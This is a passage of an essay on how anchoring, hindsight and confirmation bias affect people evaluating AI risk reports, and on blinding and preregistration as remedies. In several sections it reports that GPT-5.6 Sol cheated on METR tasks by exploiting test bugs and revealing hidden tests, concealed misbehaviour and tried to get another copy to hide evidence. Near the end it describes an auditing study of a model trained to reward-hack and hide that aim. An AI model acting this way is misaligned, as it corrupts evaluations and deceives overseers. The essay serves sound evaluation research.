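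If the influence is unintentional, evaluators who give the common reassurance that they made up their own minds after reading the developer's conclusion can be sincere but mistaken. This finding also undermines any plan to have evaluators estimate how much the developer's report affected them and correct for it.

An external reviewer of an AI risk report always sees the developer's judgement before forming its own. The reviewer can still disagree, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows. But nobody knows whether METR would have been more or less critical if it had seen the underlying evidence without Anthropic's argument.

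Showing evaluators a starting value can make their ratings agree more. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 paid online workers to rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half of the workers also saw a reference reply with a value of 100. These workers' ratings were closer to 100 than the others' and generally agreed more with each other.

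Researchers often take agreement between raters as a sign that a measurement is reliable. Santhanam and colleagues suggest that at least some of the agreement here may have come from the number on the screen. The reference reply also gave the workers who saw it a shared scale, which would explain part of the agreement without any bias. Workers without a reference had no common unit, so one person's 10 could have meant the same as another's 80. A fairer test would have compared the group with others who saw the same reply with a different value, such as 50. The chatbots were also primitive by current standards, and rating the readability of a sentence takes much less expertise than judging whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

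### Reviewers who revise their own scores

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of anchoring in peer review and found no significant evidence of it. They tested whether reviewers stick to their own first scores after learning that they were mistaken. Conferences usually let authors respond to criticism, and authors often complain that reviewers ignore their responses. At a large conference in 2016, fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after the authors responded.

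It is hard to test in a real conference whether reviewers stick to their first judgement, because a reviewer who doesn't change a score may have a good reason. The authors' response might be weak, or the reviewer might be penalising them for having made the mistake. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by deceiving their participants. They wrote a fake paper about a tool for spotting untrustworthy products in online shops, and put its main result in an animated chart. They recruited 108 people who had or were studying for a PhD and had recently published in computer science, and randomly assigned half of them to see the chart stuck on its first frame. The frozen chart showed the tool raising a rating from 2.21 to only 2.23 on a five-point scale, while the working animation ended at 2.63.

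After the reviewers with the frozen chart wrote their reviews, the experimenter pretended to notice a fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores. Everyone had now seen the same paper, and nobody could blame its authors for the broken chart. If these reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have been lower than those of the control group, who had seen the working chart from the start.

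The chart most affected the score for how well the paper's evidence supported its conclusions. That score averaged 1.91 out of 4 before the correction and 2.39 after it, compared with 2.35 in the control group, so it showed no sign of anchoring. The overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the control group. This increase was about three quarters of the initial gap, and the remaining 0.13 points could easily be chance, since the standard error on a comparison of this size is about 0.3 points.

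Liu and colleagues note that scores varied more than they had expected when they chose the number of participants, so they could have missed a real effect. The frozen chart had also lowered initial overall scores by only half a point, so even strong anchoring would have made only a small difference to the revised scores. Among the 13 people in each group who felt least sure of their reviews, those shown the frozen chart gave revised scores about half a point below the control group's. This may mean that unsure reviewers do anchor, but with so few people it may also be chance.

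The experiment is good evidence that people will revise a specific judgement when shown an undeniable error, but weaker evidence about their overall verdicts. Of the 54 reviewers with the frozen chart, 22 changed their score for the paper's evidence, but only 15 changed their overall score. An AI evaluator who learns that a test had a bug would probably correct the test score. It's unclear whether they would also revise their conclusion about the model's overall risk to what it would have been if they had never seen the wrong score.

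### Why the experiments give different answers

The results of these studies are more compatible than they seem, even though some found an effect and one didn't. Liu and colleagues and Stelmakh and colleagues both report how often a randomly chosen review from one group has a higher score than a randomly chosen review from the other, counting ties as half, so no effect would give 50%. In the study of rejected papers, reviewers who didn't know about the rejection gave the higher score 58% of the time. In the study of the frozen chart, the control group gave the higher overall score 50% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 40% to 61%, which includes an effect as large as the one for rejected papers. The null result therefore doesn't show that anchoring on one's own score is weaker than the influence of somebody else's verdict.

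Participants in the studies also faced different tasks. A reviewer whose chart had frozen knew what was wrong with the first score and what to replace it with. A reviewer who learned that a conference had rejected the paper had no error to correct, and the rejection was a reason to think less of the paper. An auditor who knew management's rating was in a similar position. It makes sense that people discard an earlier judgement when they learn that it rested on an error, but keep using one that might be right.

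Social pressure may matter too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each participant reviewed alone with an experimenter. Reviewers at a real conference can see each other's comments and may not want to back down in public, which Liu and colleagues suggest could make them anchor more strongly on their own opinions. But they also mention a large randomised trial at a machine learning conference that found no evidence of herding in discussions between reviewers, so the social explanation isn't certain either.

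A wider survey of the evidence gives some reason not to expect large effects. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments from working peer review systems. Changes to the process often altered what reviewers did, such as how much effort they made, without much altering their judgement of the work. Judgements did respond to who the reviewers were and to which information the process made prominent, and an earlier verdict at the top of a document is certainly prominent. Boudreau also argues that reviewers have the least to go on when work is at the frontier of knowledge, because they have to judge it by the methods and theories it is meant to go beyond.

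Outsiders have no known answer against which to check many judgements about AI risk, such as whether Mythos 5 had crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. An earlier conclusion is likely to have more influence on these judgements than on whether a model solved a particular coding task, which anyone can check. It also usually comes with a long argument by people who know the model better than the reader does, whereas the peer reviewers saw only a few scores or a single line about a rejection. A developer's argument gives an evaluator better reasons to change their judgement, but it can also mislead them in more ways, because it determines which questions seem important and which explanations come to mind first.

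None of these experiments tested people who review AI safety claims, so they can't give a value of w for external evaluators. The evidence is good enough to expect an earlier result to have some influence, even on careful experts who are unaware of the influence, but too mixed to say how large it will be.

Internal teams face the same problem with their own past conclusions, as when Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5. The comparison was efficient, and the earlier verdict was relevant evidence. But if a company assesses each new model by how it differs from the last one, a series of small, reasonable adjustments can add up to a conclusion far from the one it would reach by starting afresh. The frozen chart experiment is only partly reassuring, because its reviewers learned that they had been wrong. A team whose earlier verdict was slightly too optimistic may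 never get such a clear correction.

### Judging a decision when you know how it turned out

Sometimes the earlier result is an event, such as an AI incident. An evaluator who investigates an incident already knows that something went wrong, and Stelmakh and colleagues briefly describe two ways this knowledge can distort the investigation.

Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied in their 1975 paper *I Knew It Would Happen*, is the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. It would lead an investigator to say that a developer should have seen an incident coming. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey examined outcome bias in 1988. People judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if they can see everything the decision-maker knew at the time. This bias could lead the investigator to call the developer's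 decision reckless even while accepting that nobody could have seen the incident coming.

An outcome, like an anchor, is often real evidence, and the mistake is to give it too much weight. In the earlier example, the internal team puts the risk of a serious harm at 2% and the outsider puts it at 12%. If the harm occurs, a reader who initially found the two figures equally credible should raise the probability of the outsider's figure from 50% to about 86%, because the harm was six times as likely under that figure as under the internal team's. If the harm doesn't occur, the reader should lower that probability only from 50% to about 47%, because the harm was unlikely under both figures.

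An uneventful release is very weak evidence that a developer's risk assessment was sound, though it's easy to treat it as vindication. Doing so is outcome bias in the developer's favour. It probably gets less attention than bias against a developer after something goes wrong, because nobody commissions an investigation when nothing has. A developer could have a string of successful releases despite a poor method for estimating risk, and both its staff and its outside evaluators might trust the method a little more after each one.

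Knowing that an incident occurred can make earlier decisions look more careless than they were. Suppose that a developer's monitoring system produces a thousand similar alerts, staff dismiss all of them after a quick look, and one turns out to have been the first sign of a break-in. An investigator who works backwards from the break-in will find that alert and may wonder how anyone missed it, although at the time it looked like the other 999. The staff may well have been careless, but if so, they were careless about all thousand. The way to find out is to have someone who doesn't know which alert mattered examine how staff handled a sample of them.

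If the investigator has a complete record of what the staff knew and did, the outcome is no further evidence of whether the staff acted reasonably. But records are rarely complete, and the developer usually controls them, so the incident itself may be a legitimate reason to suspect that the records leave something out. An investigator who refused to consider the outcome would be ignoring evidence, as would an evaluator who refused to learn anything from the internal team.

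Hindsight also affects people's memory of their own predictions. After an incident, an internal team may remember being more worried than it was, and so may an external evaluator who raised no objection. Dated estimates written before release are the only reliable record of what each expected.

Careful thought seems to reduce this bias somewhat. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Max Bazerman, in which knowing the outcome biased people less when they were in a rational frame of mind. But the students who reviewed the rejected papers were also working slowly and analytically, and had a reason to do it well, yet one line on the first page still lowered their scores.

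## Confirmation bias in gathering and reading evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or check evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. For example, an evaluator who has read that a model is safe may not only lower their estimate of the risk but also choose easier tests, interpret an unclear result as a sign of safety, or look for mistakes only in results that surprise them.

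Confirmation bias depends on what a person already believes, whereas anchoring can arise from a number alone. Motivated reasoning pulls people towards the conclusion they want. An evaluator who expects to find that a model is dangerous may take every odd result as a sign of danger, even while hoping to be wrong. In an AI company, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are hard to separate because the internal team usually both expects and wants its model to be safe enough to release.

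It can be reasonable to treat evidence unevenly. If a bathroom scale shows that you weigh 400 kilos, it makes sense to step on it again. But a faulty scale can also show roughly the weight you expected, and then you probably won't check it.

### Tests that nobody runs

Evaluators usually measure hacking ability with proxy tasks, which are simplified stand-ins for a real attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that confirmation bias could lead developers to choose proxy tasks that are less likely to bring out the dangerous ability.

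Suppose a team expects a model to be bad at long attacks. It might run 40 short tasks and only two long ones, which would seem sensible because long tasks are slow and expensive. If the model fails both long tasks, the team will probably move on. All 42 results can be correct and honestly reported even though nobody tried very hard to find out whether the model can carry out a long attack.

*Justice at Risk?* (2025) reports that crime scene investigators approached securing trace evidence differently depending on whether they had been told beforehand that the death was a suicide or a violent one. This matters because a second expert can re-examine a misread sample but not one that nobody collected. An external reviewer of a risk report has the same difficulty, since they have to think of the missing test themselves just after reading an argument that the existing tests are enough.

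### Three readings of one evaluation

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced an ambiguous result that could make the model look unremarkable or far ahead of its competitors, depending on how METR scored cheating. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) put the lowest figure roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

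There is a decent argument for each rule. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. A model that finds the expected answer in hidden source code hasn't shown that it can do the task, so giving it credit seems wrong. But counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. Cheating can also take skill. In one case the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests, and somebody worried about hacking might care more about that ability than about the one the task was meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, even though it sounds like a neutral choice.

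Someone who expected a modest improvement on earlier models would probably find the case for 11.3 hours convincing, while someone who expected a large one would be drawn to the higher figures, and neither would have to say anything false. METR's existing standard rule gave it some protection against this, but it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend instead.

A trend creates an expectation about a model before anyone tests it, so METR's conclusion rested partly on what it would have believed without the test. Relying on that expectation is reasonable when test results are unclear, but it is a poor way to detect a model that breaks the trend, which is the kind evaluators most need to catch.

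METR also had to interpret the model's misbehaviour. It had seen cheating and concealment, and OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

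That reasoning is at least consistent, though it may sound perverse. If seeing overt misbehaviour makes you more confident in a developer's monitoring, then not seeing it should make you less confident. An evaluator who found both outcomes reassuring would learn nothing from either. Because METR wrote this down in advance, people will find it harder to welcome less overt misbehaviour from the next model without asking why there is less.

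### Rechecking only some of the results

Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and the test is wrong 20% of the time for both safe and dangerous models. It will miss 4 dangerous models and raise false alarms about 16 safe ones. Half of its 32 alarms are therefore false, but only 4 of its 68 reassuring results are wrong.

A team with little time could reasonably decide to recheck only the alarms, since they are much more likely to be wrong than passes. If it repeats the test on those 32 models and accepts the second result, false alarms fall from 16 to 3.2. But the repeat also wrongly clears a fifth of the 16 dangerous models that the first test caught, so the number of dangerous models missed rises from 4 to 7.2. Because total mistakes fall from 20 to about 10, the team may well feel that the extra checks worked, even though they nearly doubled the number of dangerous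 models it lets through.

An outsider who worries mainly about missed dangers might instead recheck only the reassuring results. This cuts missed dangers from 4 to 0.8 but raises false alarms from 16 to 28.8.

| Procedure | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test per model | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Recheck alarms only | 7.2 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Recheck reassuring results only | 0.8 | 28.8 | 68 |
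| Recheck everything, with a third test to settle disagreements | 2.1 | 8.3 | 132 |

The insiders would call 16 of the models dangerous and the outsider would call 48 dangerous, when the true number is 20. Both would have done extra work and reported their results accurately.

The better policy depends on how bad each mistake is. Rechecking alarms removes 12.8 false alarms but adds 3.2 missed dangers, so it is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed danger is more than four times as bad, rechecking reassuring results is worthwhile instead. For a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, most people would probably consider a missed danger well over four times as bad.

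These figures assume that errors in the two runs are independent. If a flaw in the test affects both runs, rechecking will have less effect in either direction. Evaluators also recheck results by looking for bugs, and a team that looks only after an alarming result will mostly find bugs that cause false alarms. Evaluators could reveal this imbalance by reporting how many alarming and non-alarming results they rechecked.

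### People checking an AI model's answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people check answers from an AI model that they know is usually right. In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language, so most participants knew little about them. The model's answer was right for exactly three of the four questions. Participants first guessed and said how confident they were, then questioned the model in an open-ended chat and answered again.

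Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model itself got 75% right, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer. The probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

Most of that rise was reasonable. Someone who knows no Lojban should give an answer a probability of about 75% if it comes from a source that is right 75% of the time. Participants also showed some ability to tell when the model was wrong. The average shift would have taken someone who started at 50% to about 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right, but only 69% when it was wrong. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from the model's replies, or both.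 In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation.

Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. They moved less towards the model's answer (from 50%, the average shift would have taken them to about 75%, compared with 83% for the others). Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, but they were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so somebody should repeat it. Participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because the other group deferred more to a model that was usually right. This could still be a good trade in a safety evaluation if the main worry is a wrong but reassuring answer.

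The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read a long answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, also got 73%.

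These similar scores don't by themselves show bias. If two sources are about equally reliable and each gives only an answer of "A" or "B", combining them doesn't improve accuracy, because you have to guess whenever they disagree. The stronger evidence is that participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. This was true even of the 39 people in a second wave, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

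Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. This could have happened with one of their Lojban questions, in which participants had to choose which of two sentences, differing in a single word, correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's answer explained the whole sentence, and one of the suggested research questions was whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so checking them could not help anyone choose. A participant who confirmed their meaning might still have trusted GPT-4 a little more.

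A reviewer can make the same mistake with a risk report. Suppose the reviewer verifies a dozen statements about how a developer tested its model, all of which would be true whether the model was safe or dangerous. The reviewer has learned something useful, that the developer describes its work accurately, but almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

Confidence may also have risen for another reason. GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where the material online was misleading, in which case careful researchers would have made mistakes too. Comparing how people did on those questions with and without GPT-4's answer would help to settle this, but it would take many more people working alone than the ten in this group, whose scores varied widely. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%.

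OpenAI's models from 2023 are much weaker than current ones, but this finding is about the people who checked them. Newer models are right more often, so deferring to them causes fewer errors on average, but their remaining mistakes may come with fewer contradictions for a sceptical reader to notice. Professional evaluators know far more than these participants did, but their questions are also harder and seldom have just two possible answers. Recchia and colleagues also point out that evaluators may be biased before they see any answer, for example if they assume that a very competent model is also well behaved.

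Expert knowledge may help more than clever questioning. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a more optimistic 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. They found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model did worse. The gains may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. If so, an external evaluator would be most useful where they know something the developer doesn't.

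### Forensic examiners

After the Madrid bombings in 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint to an innocent American, Brandon Mayfield. Two years later, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used this well-known error in an experiment. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in earlier casework, but said the prints came from the Mayfield case. The Psychologist reported that only one expert still called the prints a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

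Dror and Charlton then tested the effect of more ordinary information. Six experts each unknowingly re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Four pairs came with no extra information, and the other four came with details that suggested the expert's earlier conclusion was wrong, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements.

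That figure is 4 changes out of 24 judgements. The experts also changed 2 of the 24 judgements that came with no extra information, and a difference of two could easily be chance. In all four changes in the biased cases, the expert withdrew an earlier match. Nobody changed a non-match to a match when the details suggested guilt. This small experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own, and no evidence that a confession makes examiners see false matches. The Mayfield experiment had only five participants but is more convincing, because four of them changed their judgement, far more than one would expect from ordinary inconsistency.

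In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines and judged two too flawed to be useful. Information about the suspect or crime affected practitioners' or trainees' conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that examined it. All four studies of examiners who knew about a previous decision found that it influenced them. Those examiners are the most similar to an external evaluator who has read the developer's conclusion. The Innocence Project has an interest in showing that forensic evidence is fallible, but these effects have been found well beyond one research group's work on fingerprints.

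Bias seems more likely to change a decision when the evidence is ambiguous. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) identifies ambiguity and expertise as key influences on whether this happens. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, five of the six changed judgements involved difficult fingerprints. Bias probably also has more effect on AI evaluations when risk thresholds are vague.

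Some forensic scientists object that background information makes their decisions more accurate, since a confession, for example, is evidence of guilt. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a reply by William Thompson, who modelled what happens when irrelevant information leads an examiner to require less similarity before declaring a match. He found that this can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The court will also usually hear about the confession separately, and will count it twice if it has influenced the fingerprint evidence. Readers can likewise count an AI developer's result twice if it has influenced an external evaluation.

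### Arguments written to show that something is safe

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power often write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Leading AI developers have started to include safety cases in their policies, and a risk report serves a similar purpose.

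Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases invite confirmation bias. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) is among the best-known critiques of the format. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises one of her main objections as the tendency of writers to seek evidence for a conclusion they have already chosen. If their task is to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is, and they can nearly always find some.

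Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". A higher accident rate wouldn't show that safety cases cause accidents, because regulators are more likely to demand them in industries that are already dangerous.

The best-known example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had finished the safety case the year before, after nearly four years of work. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his explanation that those involved widely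 assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described such safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies because they contained arguments that an aircraft was safe but no examination of why it might not be. He had recommended calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. AI developers' risk reports already have that sort of name, though a name alone probably makes little difference.

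The Nimrod safety case had other problems besides confirmation bias. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and 40% of the risks it listed, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write future cases themselves. His recommendation doesn't support leaving safety cases to AI developers, who are in the manufacturer's position and often the operator's too. He still considered safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

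Other supporters of safety cases also take the criticism seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

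To counter confirmation bias, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks writers of an assurance case to search systematically for "defeaters", meaning reasons the argument might fail, and to record each one with their answer to it. They can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion. The paper calls external reviewers a good defence against this bias, but says they are usually involved only occasionally and towards the end. By then the writers have already chosen most of the evidence.

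*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters, or reasons for doubt, for a sample AI safety case. One is that an AI might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing its abilities with a human's would understate the risk. The table lists this problem as unresolved for the argument that the AI is incapable of causing harm, but as less serious overall because the case relies more on controls around the AI. That may be correct, but someone had to judge that the controls were good enough to make up for the gap, and a person who already believed the system was safe would accept this more easily. Listing defeaters helps readers find and challenge such judgements, even if it doesn't remove the bias.

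*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore recommends giving the job of finding gaps to people whose goal is the opposite of the writers'. The earlier example of 100 models suggests that the result depends on who goes last. If an opponent first rechecks all the reassuring results and the internal team then rechecks all the remaining alarms, they end up with about 5.8 false alarms and 4.6 missed dangers. In the reverse order, they end up with about 18.6 false alarms but 1.4 missed dangers. These numbers are only illustrative, because real opponents also argue as well as rerun tests. But developers usually have the last word on whether to release a model, and when the internal team goes last in this example, slightly more of the dangerous models get through than if nobody had rechecked anything.

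## Blinding and the order in which reviewers see evidence

Evaluators who know about these biases can't just decide to ignore them. Itiel Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that willpower is ineffective against bias and that trying to suppress it can make it stronger. Physicists and forensic scientists have instead developed procedures that control what people know when they make a judgement.

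### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

*Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement that physicists perform without looking at the answer. In an early example, the physicist Dunnington measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. He needed the exact size of one angle in his apparatus to calculate the answer, and he didn't measure that angle accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

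*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* explains that physicists blind their analyses because they tend to look for bugs until their result agrees with the accepted value and then stop. Suppose the true value is 10 but the accepted value is 12. A team's analysis has two bugs, one that adds 2 and one that subtracts 2, so the team initially gets the right answer, 10. It looks for a mistake because 10 isn't the accepted value, happens to fix the bug that subtracts 2, and stops looking when it gets 12, which is wrong. A team that couldn't see its result would have had no reason to stop at 12.

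In a modern blind analysis, the team develops its method on simulated data, or on a small part of the real data that it will leave out of the final result. A computer can also add a secret number to the answer. *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*, a study of exploding stars, used hidden offsets that stayed fixed, so the team could see how much a change in method moved the answer, but not whether it moved towards the expected value. The team looks for errors while the answer is hidden. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), its members must then agree to reveal the answer without changing any step, and to accept the result. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) allows an exception for changes that it would seem stupid not to make. For example, if every sign of dark matter appeared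 at midnight on the first Saturday of the month, the team should probably look for another explanation.

An AI evaluator could use a secret multiplier when deciding how to score cheating by a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a computer multiplied all three of METR's time horizons by the same unknown number, METR would still see that the highest was more than 20 times the lowest, but not which was closest to the long-term trend. A wish to match the trend therefore couldn't affect its choice of scoring rule. But an evaluator who wanted a low figure would still know to count cheating as failure. Blinding is easier in a trial like Anthropic's bioweapons study, because graders can mark the plans without knowing which participants had Claude.

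The evidence that blind analysis prevents errors is mostly circumstantial. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested blind analysis to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks, after noticing that their result involved several corrections and decisions about which experimental runs to accept. The group published no further results on free quarks. An earlier review of four physical quantities found that measurements fitted the average published at the time better than the value accepted later, which is what would happen if physicists stopped looking for bugs too soon. But *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) points out that the large shifts in value coincided with large improvements in accuracy, so new techniques may explain them. The review itself did not conclusively attribute the pattern to bias.

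*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* warns that blinding can also make it much harder to find systematic errors. An AI evaluator who couldn't see that a model had scored zero on every task might not discover that the model's software tools were broken.

Stanford News (2015) reported that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter want other sciences to use blind analysis more widely. However, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) treat its effectiveness as a question for further research. They expect it to be difficult to hide the result without hiding what analysts need, and to persuade people to adopt a method that may make it harder to get the result they want. The second difficulty would be especially serious for an AI developer with a release date.

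### Showing the evidence in stages

Forensic examiners often can't be fully blinded, because they have to compare evidence from the crime scene with something from a suspect. Linear sequential unmasking instead controls the order in which they see the two. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure restricts which changes examiners can make afterwards and requires them to document any changes. Without these rules, an examiner might "find" a feature in a smudged print because the suspect's print has it.

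Dror and others later expanded the procedure to other kinds of expert judgement. Under the expanded version, experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet to help laboratories do this. Irrelevant information often reaches experts; Dror reports that fingerprint experts learn about a suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

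Experts don't always agree on the best order. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about sexual abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's police interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate and unbiased evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Three would start with the suspect's statement, to help them think of other explanations. AI evaluators face a similar choice about whether to look first at a model's full transcripts, which may contain one alarming but unrepresentative conversation, or at summary scores that somebody else calculated.

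In April 2024 a court in Oregon ruled that prosecutors could not tell the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions. The second examiner had known those conclusions before starting, and the court saw this as a reason to question the verification's value. Nearly every external review of an AI risk report has the same weakness, because the reviewers know the developer's conclusions before they start. The ruling suggests that developers shouldn't present such reviews as independent confirmation, though it doesn't imply that the reviews are wrong.

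There is little evidence that controlling the order reduces bias. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested it on assessments of criminal risk and found that it didn't protect against biasing information. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who had both helped to develop the expanded procedure, criticised the study's validity. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that the procedure was still promising and that they had tested only one core part of it. For now, the best reason to use the procedure may be the record it creates. Otgaar and colleagues advise experts to document, after each new piece of evidence, whether their preliminary conclusion changed. Other people can then see how much late information swayed an expert, even if the procedure did nothing to reduce its influence.

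### Committing to tests and thresholds in advance

If an evaluator preregisters tests, scoring rules and thresholds, others will notice a later switch to ones that give a more welcome result. The UK AI Security Institute already preregisters much of its work.

Preregistration alone may not be enough, judging by its record in psychology. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics. It did not find that the preregistered studies confirmed fewer of their hypotheses, as the team had expected because preregistration should leave researchers less freedom to search for a positive result. Preregistered studies did typically have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

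A stricter version, the registered report, has more encouraging results. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes how a journal reviews the researchers' plan and commits to publishing the study before they collect any data. After that, they can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary papers. *Registered reports* examined experiments on alleged psychic abilities, where 8.4% of the tests in registered reports were statistically significant, against 28.4% in other papers. If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold, and the registered reports came much closer to that rate. Some of the gap in both comparisons may come from researchers choosing registered reports for ideas they are less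 sure of.

These figures suggest that a promise to publish matters at least as much as a written plan. A developer could make a similar promise by agreeing, before anyone runs the tests, that the evaluator may publish whatever it finds. The developer could also say in advance which results would lead it to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2. It may have good reasons to change those criteria later, such as a faulty test, but readers would know that it had changed them after seeing the scores.

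Evaluators who haven't settled on a method can still ask others to judge the options without seeing the results. In *Many hands make tight work* (2015), Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann describe giving 29 research teams the same data and asking whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers rated the validity of each other's methods without seeing the results. Twenty teams found a significant link and nine didn't, and the researchers never agreed on a single best method. AI evaluators could compare rules for scoring cheating in the same way, before seeing the time horizon each rule produces.

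### Testing evaluators on planted faults

An evaluator can follow all of these procedures and still be bad at finding problems. Researchers can measure this skill with an auditing game, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model trained to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people score its behaviour, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). All four examined the same model, so the result is better evidence of how hard that fault was to find than of how often such teams find faults.

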